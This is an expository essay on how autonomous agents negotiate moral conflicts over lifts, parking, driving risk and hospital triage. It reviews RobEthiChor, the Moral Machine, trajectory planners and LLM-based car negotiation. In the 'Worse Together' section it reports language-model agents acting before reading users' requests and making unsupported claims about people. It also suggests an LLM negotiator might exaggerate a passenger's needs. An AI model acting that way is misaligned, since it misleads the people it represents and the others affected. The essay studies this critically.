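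Passengers also tell the robot which conditions apply to them, such as being elderly or injured. Each condition is true or false, and a true one activates the matching disposition. The robot can check some things itself, for example by comparing the passenger's boarding card with flight updates.

When two robots want the same lift, they take turns making offers under nearly the same rules as the two sides of the mall robot. Each robot asks to use the lift first, disclosing one of its user's conditions and adding another with each new offer. The robot that receives an offer calculates its utility:

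utility = receiver's grades for the conditions in the offer − receiver's grades for all of its own user's conditions

Both halves of the formula use the receiver's grades, so neither robot needs to see the other user's profile. The receiver counts all of its own user's conditions from the start, including those it hasn't disclosed. It then follows these rules:

- If the utility is above zero, it accepts, and the other user goes first.
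- Otherwise it makes a counter-offer that discloses one more condition.
- If it has no more conditions to disclose, it sends an empty offer and keeps listening.
- If it has nothing left and receives an empty offer, it quits.

If a robot quits the negotiation, both robots use a fallback rule from hard ethics, such as first come, first served. The robot that doesn't get the lift waits or looks for another one.

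In the paper's example, Alice is an athlete with an injured leg, and Bob is an elderly man whose flight is about to board. Bob's robot first discloses that he is elderly, which Alice grades at 2. Her own conditions, an injury and anxiety about flying, score 4. The utility is 2 − 4 = −2, so her robot refuses and discloses her injury. Bob's robot also refuses and discloses his boarding emergency, which Alice grades at 5. His claim now scores 2 + 5 = 7 and the utility is 7 − 4 = 3, so her robot lets him go first.

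The score of 4 doesn't match the paper's table of Alice's grades, which gives injury a 3 at the airport and has no grade for anxiety about flying. A grade of 1 for anxiety would explain the 4, as would using her hospital grade for injury by mistake. With a score of 3, the utilities would be −1 and 4, and her robot would make the same choices, but in a closer case one point could decide who goes first.

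### What the tests measured

Memon and colleagues invented ten users and gave each a set of conditions and grades for two settings, the airport and a hospital where two robots meet in a narrow corridor. Each of the 45 possible pairs of users negotiated four times in each setting, on two small wheeled robots, for 180 runs per setting. The robots agreed in 77.8 percent of runs at the airport and 73.3 percent in the hospital. Negotiations took 0.672 seconds on average, over four to nine rounds. For 16 of the 45 pairs, the result differed between the two settings.

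A given pair always produced the same result in a given setting, so there are only 45 distinct cases per setting. The robots agreed in 35 of these at the airport and 33 in the hospital. An agreement means that one robot gave way, because the robots have nothing to trade. The invented users in the test included an Alice and a Bob, but unlike the pair in the worked example, their robots failed to agree at the airport, because neither user's profile favoured the other person. In the hospital, Bob's robot gave way because his profile there favoured injured people.

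All the results matched a "ground truth" that one researcher had worked out by hand from the profiles and a second had checked independently. This is good evidence that the software follows its rules correctly, even when two robots exchange messages over a wireless network. But because the researchers derived the expected results from the same invented profiles, the test doesn't show whether the rules lead to good decisions, or to ones users would accept. The mall robot's test has the same limitation, since Reichert and colleagues compared 90 simulated cases with the results they expected for ten fictional users, and all of them matched. A more informative test would ask real people who should go first in each case and compare their answers with the robots' decisions. Memon and colleagues plan to study real users.

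They also tested the system on much more complicated users, whose profiles and conditions they generated at random. Each disposition had one matching condition. The table gives the average time in seconds when the software ran on the robots themselves.

| Dispositions in each profile | 10% of conditions true | 50% true | 100% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
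| 100 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 11.5 |

The time depends mainly on how many rounds the robots need, which rises with the number of true conditions. Profile length alone makes little difference. Running the software on a separate computer roughly halved the times. The ten invented users had at most eight true conditions each, so the slowest cases are unlikely to arise in practice. A one-second delay is acceptable when negotiating over a lift or a parking space, but not when a car is about to crash.

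### Who gives way?

Each new offer repeats the previous one and adds another reason. A robot that would accept the other user's complete list of conditions will therefore accept at some point, as long as no condition counts against the person who has it. The result depends almost entirely on which user's claim scores higher under each profile, and ties favour the profile's owner.

| | Bob's profile favours Alice | Bob's profile favours Bob |
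|---|---|---|
| Alice's profile favours Alice | Alice goes first | fallback rule |
| Alice's profile favours Bob | depends on the order of offers | Bob goes first |

When each user's profile favours the other person, the outcome depends on who makes the first offer. In Reichert and colleagues' example grades for the mall robot, Alice grades health problems at 5 and small children at 4, while Bob grades them at 3 and 5. Suppose Alice's only condition is that she has a small child with her, and Bob's only condition is a health problem. Their sides would each give way to the other, so whichever side receives the first offer accepts it, and the person who made that offer wins. In the mall, the user who interrupts always makes the first offer, so the robot would abandon the user it was already helping.

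If each user has several conditions, the user whose robot has to disclose fewer of them before the other side agrees wins, and the order of offers matters only when the numbers are equal. Both research teams reported that which side started made no difference, so their tests evidently included no such ties. A designer could easily fix this by having the robot check whether both sides are deferring to each other and, if so, toss a coin.

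A more serious problem is that considerate users lose more often. If Alice lowered her grade for emergencies from 5 to 1, Bob's full claim would score only 3, no higher than her own, so her robot would never give way to him. She would go first if Bob's profile favoured her, and otherwise the fallback rule would decide. A user whose profile favours them strongly enough can win a negotiation or end it without agreement, but can't lose it. People who share lifts with robots every day might notice this and change their grades.

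Memon and colleagues see giving way as part of the system's purpose, since a robot may have to give up a resource to respect its user's moral beliefs. This is a reasonable defence when the user really holds those beliefs. If Alice thinks emergencies should come first, she gets the result she believes is right when Bob takes the lift. Reichert and colleagues add that users can't favour themselves directly, because their grades apply to everyone. Alice can't grade her own injury higher than the same injury in a stranger, but she can give high grades to the conditions she has and low grades to the rest.

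False claims help even more, because they count on both sides of the negotiation. If Alice falsely says she is late for her flight, her claim rises from 4 to 9 by her grades, above Bob's 7, and Bob's robot also receives a stronger case for her. Reichert and colleagues say their robot would verify some emergencies, for example by scanning a boarding pass, and detect others with sensors. They otherwise assume a cooperative environment and leave dishonest users to future work. But nobody can verify anxiety or pain this way, and any procedure that relies on private information has some version of this problem.

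### Adding up the grades

Like the mall robot, RobEthiChor never compares one user's grades with another's. But it adds up each user's own grades, which treats two 2s as worth more than a 3. In the paper's table, Alice gives 2 to elderly people, 2 to people travelling with a pet, and 3 to injured people. Her grades therefore put an elderly man with a dog ahead of an injured woman, 4 to 3, although she ranked injury above both of his conditions. If a grade of 3 were worth five points and a grade of 2 still worth two, her ranking would be the same but the injured woman would go first. Alice probably didn't have either scale in mind when she entered her grades.

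Conditions that are only true or false also can't show how serious an emergency is, a problem that would be worse in the hospital car park than at the airport. Suppose the two cars used RobEthiChor's rules, and one passenger had chest pain and the other a broken wrist. Both count as emergencies, so each car would give the two claims the same score, whatever grade its passenger gives to emergencies, and neither would give way. Under first come, first served, the space would then go to the car that arrived first, even if it carried the passenger with the broken wrist.

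Now suppose the passenger with the broken wrist also has a small child with her. As long as the passenger with chest pain gives any positive grade to parents of small children, his car lets her have the space. The two emergencies cancel out, so a minor consideration decides who gets the space. Designers could prevent this by separating life-threatening emergencies from others, or by letting the hospital's emergency rules override the negotiation, which Memon and colleagues allow. Both solutions require somebody other than the passengers to compare the emergencies.

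Memon and colleagues say their utility function follows utilitarian ethics. This is doubtful, because a utilitarian would want to know how much Alice and Bob would each lose by waiting, which RobEthiChor doesn't estimate. A passenger whose gate closes in two minutes counts the same as one whose gate closes in twenty, if both have a boarding emergency. The robots also don't take into account what will happen if they fail to agree, so the Nash product doesn't describe their bargaining. Alice's robot may refuse an offer even when the fallback rule will give Bob the lift anyway.

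### Privacy and control

RobEthiChor handles part of the privacy problem well. A user's profile, which might reveal moral or religious beliefs, never leaves that user's robot. The robots exchange only conditions, disclose them gradually, and delete them afterwards. A user can tell the robot to keep any condition secret, but someone who doesn't reveal a heart problem can't get priority for it.

Gradual disclosure protects users only if the robots agree early. A robot doesn't quit negotiating until both sides have disclosed everything their users were willing to share. So in more than a fifth of the test runs, both robots revealed all of this information and then applied a rule that doesn't use it. Memon and colleagues suggest that cryptography could help, including secure multiparty computation, which lets machines calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. This seems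 well suited to the task, since the robots only need to determine who goes first.

Users have some control because they choose their own grades, and Memon and colleagues would let them take over from the robots and talk to each other directly where possible. They note that people might prefer not to, for reasons such as shyness or the lack of a common language, and passengers in separate cars may have no way to talk. However, users can only grade the dispositions on a list that someone else wrote. A passenger who thinks everyone should have an equal chance can't tell the robot to toss a coin. Reichert and colleagues recognise that designers may build their own ethics into such a list without noticing, and recommend involving ethicists or groups of users in writing it.

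### Negotiating without a single score

In their more ambitious 2026 paper on ethics at runtime, Autili and colleagues, three of whom also worked on RobEthiChor, want machines to negotiate over values such as privacy, fairness and sustainability "without collapsing them into a single utility function". Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. More frequent flights produce better data but disturb wildlife and intrude on nearby residents' privacy. Aviation law limits what the drone may do, and within those limits conservation agencies, residents and operators may disagree about the right balance. Their views may change with the season or after a local event.

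Autili and colleagues argue that these values often can't be measured on a common scale, which is a good reason not to add them up. But they offer research questions rather than a method, and the obvious alternatives have problems. One is to return to the ranked principles of the 2023 proposal and always protect the most important one first. This would stop an elderly man's dog from tipping the balance against an injured woman. But if residents' privacy came first, the drone would have to give up any amount of useful data to avoid the slightest intrusion. Another option is to set limits, since Autili and colleagues observe that people may care about a value only up to a certain threshold. The drone could consider only flight plans that keep noise and intrusion below agreed levels. If no plan meets all the limits, somebody has to decide which one to relax.

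They also want negotiations to include more than two parties, and to take account of people who are affected but don't take part. RobEthiChor handles only two robots at a time. Reichert and colleagues suggest having the users negotiate in pairs and then combining the results, but don't say how to combine them. With three passengers, Alice's robot might give way to Bob's, Bob's to the third passenger's, and the third passenger's to Alice's, forming a cycle like the one in the vote on Ana, Ben and Carla.

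Autili and colleagues also argue that the negotiation process is itself a moral matter, because it determines who is represented and what each side must disclose. They suggest that designers specify in advance how a machine will learn and update people's preferences, detect conflicts and stay within the law, rather than specify the preferences themselves. Nobody has yet built a system that does all this.

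### One agent each, or one for everybody?

Tests on pairs of robots can't show what happens when dozens of people each have their own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used language models in four simulated settings to compare a single coordinator serving everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The teams did worse overall in every setting, even when their agents could message one another.

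One setting was a fully booked clinic. Urgent patients called during the morning, and to see one of them in time, the clinic had to move somebody else's routine appointment. Each team had between 17 and 52 agents, and it succeeded if it booked the urgent patient before a deadline and found the other patient a new appointment. In half the scenarios, a patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, while in the rest the facts arrived over two to five calls. The table gives success rates in percent.

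| Model | Coordinator, one call | Team, one call | Coordinator, several calls | Team, several calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9 | 89.6 | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1 | 82.5 | 76.3 | 67.9 |

Letting the agents message each other improved results only for GPT-5.6-terra. With Claude Opus 5, teams that could share information only through patient notes and the calendar succeeded 81.0 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for teams that could also send messages. Teams sometimes failed even when an agent had the information it needed. When Opus 5 teams failed a patient whose facts had arrived over several calls, one agent had all the facts by the end in 80 percent of cases. These agents often booked the patient for a later day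 instead of moving a routine appointment.

Better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to make the booking before ending the call. The coordinator succeeded 84.3 percent of the time, but without the new instructions, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. Still, the improvement suggests that much of the original gap came from instructions that left out the clinic's priorities, which a hospital could add.

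In another setting, personal assistants arranged a shared food order or trip, and one user had a special request, sometimes for a medical reason. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always received the request, but often acted before reading it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with and without a check that stopped agents from ordering while they had unread messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73.1 percent of reruns with the check and 45.5 percent without it. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' runs. If language models negotiated over the lift, a robot might therefore exaggerate its passenger's needs even if the passenger was honest.

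RobEthiChor's fixed rules prevent some of these failures, because its robots wait for a reply before they act and can disclose only conditions that are on record. The tasks in *Worse Together* were also mostly about coordination, not conflicting moral principles. But *Worse Together* measured outcomes for the whole group, and the RobEthiChor tests did not. Those tests recorded who won, how long the negotiation took and how many rounds it needed, so they don't show whether fewer passengers would miss their flights.

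If one company runs all the robots in an airport, a coordinator could assign the lifts according to departure times and medical needs. Separate agents make more sense for cars from different manufacturers, or for people who don't want to give all their information to a single operator. Even then, the hospital could assign the parking spaces.

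## Which moral conflicts does an autonomous vehicle have to settle?

A self-driving car can face three kinds of moral conflict. Its claim to right of way can conflict with another car's, for example in a hospital car park. On rare occasions, it can't avoid a crash and has to choose whom to hit. On every trip, it spreads small risks among the people around it, for instance by how much room it leaves a cyclist.

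Each conflict affects different people. A crash matters most to the passengers and to whoever is in the car's path, and the manufacturer may have to defend the choice in court. Everyday risks fall on everyone who uses the road, but most heavily on cyclists and pedestrians, who have no vehicle body to protect them. Right of way mainly affects the passengers of the vehicles involved and the people stuck behind them. Conflicts over right of way are the only ones in which each person affected usually has a machine that could negotiate for them.

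### Whom should a car hit?

In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues showed website visitors pictures of a driverless car with failed brakes and asked them which of two groups it should kill. The groups could differ in species (people or pets), number, age, sex, fitness and social status. They could also differ in whether they were in the car or on the road, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car would have to swerve to hit them. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million of these decisions.

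The strongest preferences were for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Their strength varied between countries, and the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. People from countries with weak legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people from very unequal countries treated those of high and low status more unequally. A manufacturer that followed local opinion would have to sell cars programmed to weigh a jaywalker's life differently in different countries.

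Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used these data in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018). They described each option by its features, such as how many people of each kind would die and whether they were crossing legally. For each of 1.3 million visitors, they estimated a weight for every feature, so that the weighted sum predicted which option that person would choose. They then averaged everyone's weights into a single model. In a new dilemma, the car scores each option with the average weights and picks the highest-scoring one.

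Averaging voters' scores can give a different answer from a majority vote. Suppose two voters each score swerving one point above staying on course, while a third scores staying on course four points higher. On average, staying on course scores two thirds of a point higher, although two of the three voters would swerve. In tests, this rarely mattered, because the averaged model nearly always picked the same option as a vote among the individual models. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover scores, but using them brings back the problem of scale. A person who answers very consistently tends to get larger weights, so someone with a rigid rule may count for more than someone who hesitates.

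Engineers often object that such dilemmas hardly ever happen. In the Moral Machine, the car has only two options and it is certain who will die, whereas a real car has uncertain sensor data and can usually do no better than brake. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, also consider classical dilemmas rare in everyday traffic. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who helped to run the Moral Machine, replied in 2019 that small risks raise the same question across millions of trips. If cars keep slightly further from lorries and slightly closer to cyclists, more cyclists will eventually die. This is a good reason to study how cars distribute risk, but not to ask whether they should spare doctors before homeless people, since a car cannot detect the occupations of the strangers it passes.

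Another objection is that popular preferences can be wrong. The visitors were also disproportionately young, male and educated, and the website forced them to choose which group to spare. Bigman and Gray reported in 2020 that when people could also say that the car should treat both groups equally, most of them did. Noothigattu and colleagues defend voting as a way to approximate society's view when people can't agree on the right principles. Awad and colleagues, more cautiously, think lawmakers don't have to follow the public but should know when a rule is likely to be unpopular.

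German and EU rules already limit how an autonomous vehicle may choose between possible victims. In 2017 the German government's ethics commission on automated driving issued 20 rules. When an accident is unavoidable, Rule 9 forbids distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. A 2021 German law made the ban on weighing personal features binding. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain the same ban and add that a car may not put the lives of its occupants above those of people outside.

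Under these rules, a car can't act on the preference for sparing the young, which was among the three strongest in the Moral Machine. Noothigattu and colleagues' system could comply if a designer deleted personal features such as age. The voters would then decide little more than how much the number of people, swerving and illegal crossing should count.

### Should passengers choose their car's ethics?

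In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that 76 percent of the participants in one survey thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people wanted to ride in cars that would protect them, and they disliked the idea of a law requiring the sacrifice. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. If self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers, a law that discourages buyers could cause more deaths than it prevents.

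Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) proposed leaving the choice to the passenger, with a control they called *The Ethical Knob*. One end of the dial gives priority to other people's lives, the other end gives priority to the passenger's, and the middle treats them all equally. Gogoll and Müller replied in the same year that the setting should be mandatory, because letting passengers choose would create a prisoner's dilemma. Each passenger is safer with the selfish setting whatever others choose, but if everybody chooses it, everybody may be less safe than under a common rule that minimises harm.

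In a Sheffield doctoral thesis, *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios*, Millan Blanquel (2021) built and simulated a more elaborate version. The passenger picks one of five theories: utilitarianism, distributive justice (after Rawls), Kantian ethics, altruism or egoism. Each theory ranks the same eight concerns in its own order. For example, altruism puts avoiding harm to people outside the car first, and egoism puts avoiding harm to passengers first. A legal limit switches the egoist setting off if it would harm two or more people to save one.

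The simulated car travels at 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres an hour, and can't stop in time. It can turn left, turn right or keep going. The five settings produced only two patterns of behaviour.

| Situation | Utilitarian and egoist | Distributive justice, Kantian and altruist |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead, left lane free | turn into the free lane | turn into the free lane |
| Pedestrians ahead and to the right, lorry approaching on the left | hit one pedestrian | hit the lorry |
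| Two pedestrians ahead, one passenger, parked car on the right | hit the parked car | hit the parked car |
| One pedestrian ahead, two passengers, parked car on the right | hit the pedestrian | hit the parked car |

Millan Blanquel attributes the similarity to the small number of manoeuvres available, and notes that the agents reasoned differently even when they acted the same way. But the last row suggests a problem with the theories as programmed. The utilitarian car hits a pedestrian, which the thesis assumes is fatal, to spare its two passengers a collision with a parked car. It does this because its first priority is to minimise the number of people harmed. Most utilitarians would accept two bruised passengers to save a life, so a passenger who chose "utilitarian" from the menu would not get the behaviour that word describes.

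There is no negotiation among the five theories, because the passenger chooses one and the other four then have no effect on the decision. The pedestrian has no say in that choice. The EU's 2022 rules also seem not to allow an egoist setting that sacrifices a pedestrian to save a passenger, even when the same number of people would die either way.

### Who should bear the everyday risks?

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) dealt with ordinary driving in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*. Several times a second, a self-driving car generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and picks the one with the lowest cost. The cost usually reflects things like comfort and progress. Geisslinger and colleagues added the risk that each path creates for each person nearby, meaning the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The heart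 of their cost function has three terms:

cost = w₁ × total risk + w₂ × inequality of risk + w₃ × burden on the worst-off

The first term is utilitarian, the second egalitarian, and the third follows maximin. Under the method's other two principles, a road user who causes a danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule, bears more of the responsibility for it, and the car should not take a path that puts anybody above a maximum acceptable risk if it has an alternative. Geisslinger and colleagues analysed the effects of these principles in 2,000 simulated scenarios.

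This planner combines several moral views in every decision by aggregating them with weights that somebody has set in advance. An invented example shows what might change if stakeholders negotiated the weights instead. A car is overtaking a cyclist while another car approaches. It can pass close to the cyclist, take a middle line, or move far over the centre line. The numbers are units of expected harm, and the last column adds the three terms with equal weights.

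| Line | People in cars | Cyclist | Total | Gap | Worst-off | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 1 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 24 |
| Middle | 4 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Far over | 9 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 9 | 27 |

With equal weights, the car takes the middle line. If the designer weights total risk more than seven times as heavily as each of the other terms, the car passes close to the cyclist.

Suppose one agent represents people in cars, another represents cyclists, and they bargain over the weights by maximizing the Nash product of their gains, without lotteries. If they fail to agree, cars will keep driving as people do today, with an expected harm of 5 to people in cars and 9 to the cyclist. Passing close reduces these harms by 4 and 1, for a product of 4. The middle line reduces them by 1 and 3, for a product of 3. Moving far over would leave people in cars worse off than now. The agents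 therefore choose weights that make the car pass close to the cyclist. The cyclist gets a poor deal because the bargaining starts from current driving, which is already bad for cyclists.

The fallback could also favour the cyclist too much. If the car had to stay behind until the other lane was empty, the cyclist would be safer than under any of the three options, so the cyclist's agent would never agree to let it pass. Geisslinger and colleagues' maximum acceptable risk offers a solution. A legal limit of 7 would rule out passing close before the bargaining began. With today's driving as the fallback, the middle line would then be the only possible deal. In this example, the limit protects the cyclist more than having an agent does.

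### An ethical adviser at a junction

A system can also use separate agents for driving and ethics. In *Implementação de agentes éticos na resolução de conflitos envolvendo veículos autônomos*, an undergraduate thesis from Brazil, Yamazaki (2026) simulated a junction with three agents: one that drives, one that judges what is ethical, and one that stands in for a human supervisor. The ethical agent, or "governor", scores braking, swerving and driving on. It adds 10 points for keeping somebody safe and 9 for obeying traffic rules, and subtracts 1 for minor damage to the car.

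If a pedestrian steps out when the car has a green light, braking scores 9, swerving scores 6 and continuing scores −1. The ethical agent recommends braking because braking leads by 3 points, and the required lead for pedestrians is 1. The required lead is 0.5 for obstacles and 4 for pedestrians near a school. If the lead is too small, the ethical agent passes the case to the supervisor.

The driving agent checks each recommendation against its own sensor data. In one scenario, the ethical agent recommended swerving around an obstacle, which scored 6.5 against 6 for braking. The driving agent rejected this because another car was alongside, requested an alternative, and then braked. This is a useful safety check, but only the ethical agent applies moral principles, so the two can disagree about facts but not about principles. The recommendations are also sensitive to small changes in score.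 Elsewhere in the thesis, braking for an obstacle scores 7, which would have made it the first recommendation.

All six scenarios ended as Yamazaki intended, but the two that went to the supervisor are odd. Near a school, braking again leads by 3 points, so the car refers the case to a human even though nobody would dispute that it should brake. In the other scenario, a pedestrian is ahead and a car is close behind. Braking and driving on both score 10 because a possible rear-end collision counts as much as running somebody over. The driving agent then stops while it waits for an answer, so it has braked before the supervisor decides anything. The supervisor is actually a program that always chooses braking when a pedestrian is involved.

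The German commission says in rule 8 that a choice between one life and another depends on the actual situation, and that nobody can standardise or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. This differs from Yamazaki's account, in which the commission requires cars to hand genuine dilemmas to a human. Rule 19 requires a car to reach a safe condition without human help in an emergency, and rule 17 aims to make abrupt handovers to the driver practically unnecessary. The commission evidently didn't expect a person to take over in the last second before a crash.

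### Cars that talk to each other

Language models can already negotiate between cars, though about movement rather than morality. *CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system tested in a driving simulator. Cars whose planned paths may conflict form a group and take turns sending messages of up to 18 words. For example, a message might be that one car will slow down and another should speed up. An evaluator then scores the plan for safety, efficiency and agreement, and its criticism goes into the next round. Separate software keeps driving each car during the negotiation, so the car doesn't have to wait for a result.

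The simulator put between two and eight cars on conflicting routes at junctions, merging lanes and lane changes. The cars completed 80 percent of the tasks without a fault, compared with 72 percent for a method that followed fixed traffic rules. At junctions, both methods completed 72 percent. Without any negotiation, the success rate was 13 percent. With messages but no evaluator, it was 65 percent, still lower than with fixed rules. When every car exchanged messages with all the others instead of only those it might hit, traffic nearly stopped, and the cars covered about 10 percent of their routes.

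In *CoLMIN*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had the cars propose several plans in each round instead of one. Negotiations reached agreement 86 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for a baseline, and needed fewer rounds. But the driving hardly improved. The driving score, which combines progress and safety, rose from CoLMDriver's 88.5 to 90.1 out of 100, and the success rate rose from 80 to 81 percent.

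CoLMIN accepts a plan if its weighted score reaches 0.85. Safety has a weight of 0.5, agreement 0.3 and efficiency 0.2. A plan with a safety score of only 0.7 can therefore pass if it is perfectly efficient and every car agrees to it. Huang and colleagues fixed these weights before the experiments, and the cars can't negotiate over them.

The cars also have no information about their passengers' values. CoLMDriver's instructions to the language model include ordinary rules of priority, such as that merging cars give way. Only one rule has moral content, which is that vehicles with special circumstances should go first in an emergency. The instructions don't define special circumstances or include a way for one car to check another's claim, so this system would not settle the dispute in the hospital car park. Once something else had settled it, the system could help by working out how one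 car can let the other pass without blocking the entrance.

### Is there time to negotiate?

CoLMIN's negotiations took 9.5 seconds on average, compared with 8.1 for the baseline. These delays are tolerable when a car can slow down and wait. Liu and colleagues found that counting the language model's delay lowered CoLMDriver's driving score in lane merging by 6.6 percent, but the score stayed above 90.

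A crash allows much less time. *SACA* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to choose emergency manoeuvres for a real car, with inflatable and virtual obstacles in some of the tests. The system began to reason when a collision was 5.5 seconds away, and the car had to act when it was 1.3 seconds away, which left 4.2 seconds. The model took 5.3 to 5.7 seconds on average, and 3.5 seconds at best. If no suitable plan is ready, the car falls back on automatic emergency manoeuvres. The reported performance covers only the runs that finished in time.

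That was one car deciding alone. If two cars took CoLMIN's average time to negotiate and then needed the same 1.3 seconds to act, they would have to predict the crash almost 11 seconds ahead. At 14 metres per second, each would still be about 150 metres from the point of impact and could avoid the crash just by braking. A method with fixed rules, such as RobEthiChor's, can be much faster, and newer language models and chips will probably shorten the delays too. But many dangers, such as a child running out between parked cars, appear less than two seconds before impact.

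Faster negotiation also wouldn't include pedestrians and cyclists, who have no agent to exchange messages with the car. People can therefore negotiate crash choices and the distribution of everyday risk only in advance, when every affected group can be represented and nobody knows who the victim will be. Not knowing may make agreement easier, because most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, and so have a reason to want a rule they could accept in either role.

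Rakow and colleagues propose a procedure for doing this, though they haven't tested it. Developers start with a rough model that gives only a little weight to, say, cyclists' comfort. They then search for situations in which the car drives legally but frightens a cyclist, show these to cyclists, and revise the model. The cyclists may bring up things the developers hadn't thought of, such as noise or splashing water. Once developers understand the conflict, they can often remove it, for example by adding sensors that detect when a cyclist is uncomfortable, prohibiting close overtaking, or letting the car arrive later.

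For conflicts that remain, the developers specify in advance what the car may decide by itself. In one example, a car on a motorway may trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic on its own, but if it estimates at least an 85 percent chance that the trip will take over 20 percent longer, it must ask the driver. When a conflict exceeds its authority, the car passes the decision to a driver, a remote operator or another system. It also estimates how long an answer would still be useful and prepares a fallback manoeuvre in case none arrives in time. In an emergency, the answer will often come too late, so the choice of fallback manoeuvre may be the most important moral decision the developers make.

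Right of way is the best candidate for negotiation on the road. Rakow and colleagues describe two cars that reach a narrow stretch of road at the same time. Each has the goals of going first and avoiding a collision, so they need to agree on which one waits. They can stop while they negotiate, and everyone with a direct stake is in one of the two cars.

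## What happens when agents negotiate over hospital triage?

Most triage decisions allow more time than a car crash does, and agents could also negotiate a hospital's policy months before anybody needs it. But hospitals and ethicists have spent decades looking for ways to combine moral principles, so software agents are worth using only if they improve on the existing compromises.

### Eight principles

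*Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) sorts previously proposed principles into four families and assesses which ones belong in a fair system.

| Family | Principle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Treating people equally | Lottery | include |
| Treating people equally | First come, first served | exclude |
| Favouring the worst-off | Sickest first | exclude |
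| Favouring the worst-off | Youngest first | include |
| Maximising total benefits | Save the most lives | include |
| Maximising total benefits | Save the most life-years | include |
| Usefulness to others | Priority for people who can help in future | only in some public health emergencies |
| Usefulness to others | Reward for people who helped in the past | only for irreplaceable people who suffered serious losses |

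These principles conflict in ordinary cases. Persad and colleagues imagine a choice between saving one 20-year-old who might live another 60 years and saving three 70-year-olds who could each live another ten. Saving the most lives favours the three older patients, but saving the most life-years favours the 20-year-old, by 60 to 30, as does putting the youngest first. The two principles for helping the worst-off also conflict, because the sickest patient is often not the youngest.

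A hospital can't avoid the conflict by treating people according to "medical need", because every medical criterion involves values. A doctor can estimate the chance that a transplant will work, but deciding how much that chance should count is a value judgment.

Persad and colleagues reject two popular principles outright. First come, first served tends to favour people who hear about a treatment early, travel quickly and can queue without worrying about work or childcare. Sickest first neglects people who are less ill now but will be just as ill later, when there may be no organ left for them. The first objection also applies to the airport and shopping-mall robots, which can fall back on order of arrival when they fail to agree. In a hospital, that fallback would give well-connected patients a reason to refuse a deal.

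The remaining principles each leave something out, so Persad and colleagues combine them into the "complete lives system". It gives the highest priority to people between about 15 and 40, and less to infants and the old. Prognosis and the number of lives saved also count, lotteries are allowed between roughly equal patients, and in emergencies people who can help to save others get preference. The obvious objection is that the system discriminates against older people. Persad and colleagues reply that everyone who is 65 was once 25, so the rule treats people equally over a whole life. This reply works better for a rule that has existed for decades than for one that a hospital adopts in an emergency, because today's 65-year-olds did not get that priority when they were young.

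They describe their system as a framework, not an algorithm. It leaves open how much each principle counts, which agents might negotiate.

### Points and reserves

One established way to combine principles is to give patients points. The United Network for Organ Sharing, which runs organ allocation in the United States, gave patients points for waiting time, for how ill they were and for how well they matched the donor. In 2009 it allocated kidneys mainly by waiting time and gave more weight to sickness for hearts. A points system can include any principle, and its managers can easily change a weight. It can also be manipulated, and Persad and colleagues describe well-off patients who joined several waiting lists and transplant centres that misrepresented how ill their patients were. Software agents acting for patients would have the same incentives.

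At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the most common system for allocating scarce treatments used a single order of priority for all patients and every unit. Critics argued that this discriminated against disadvantaged communities. In *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments*, Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues (2020) traced much of the problem to the single order and proposed a reserve system, in which the hospital divides its ventilators into groups, each with its own order of priority. Policy Y in the earlier bargaining example, which set aside some ventilators for people with long illnesses, was a simple reserve system.

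Suppose a hospital has four ventilators and six patients.

| Patient | Chance of recovery | Ill for years |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | no |
| B | 80% | yes |
| C | 75% | no |
| D | 70% | no |
| E | 60% | yes |
| F | 50% | yes |

If the hospital ranks all patients in a single order by their chance of recovery, A, B, C and D get the ventilators. If it instead reserves one ventilator for people with long illnesses and assigns it last, A, B and C get the open ventilators, and the reserved one goes to E instead of D. The expected number of survivors falls from 3.15 to 3.05.

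If the hospital assigns the reserved ventilator first, it goes to B, who would have had one anyway. The open ones then go to A, C and D, so the reserve changes nothing. In this case, the order of assignment determines whether the reserve helps anybody.

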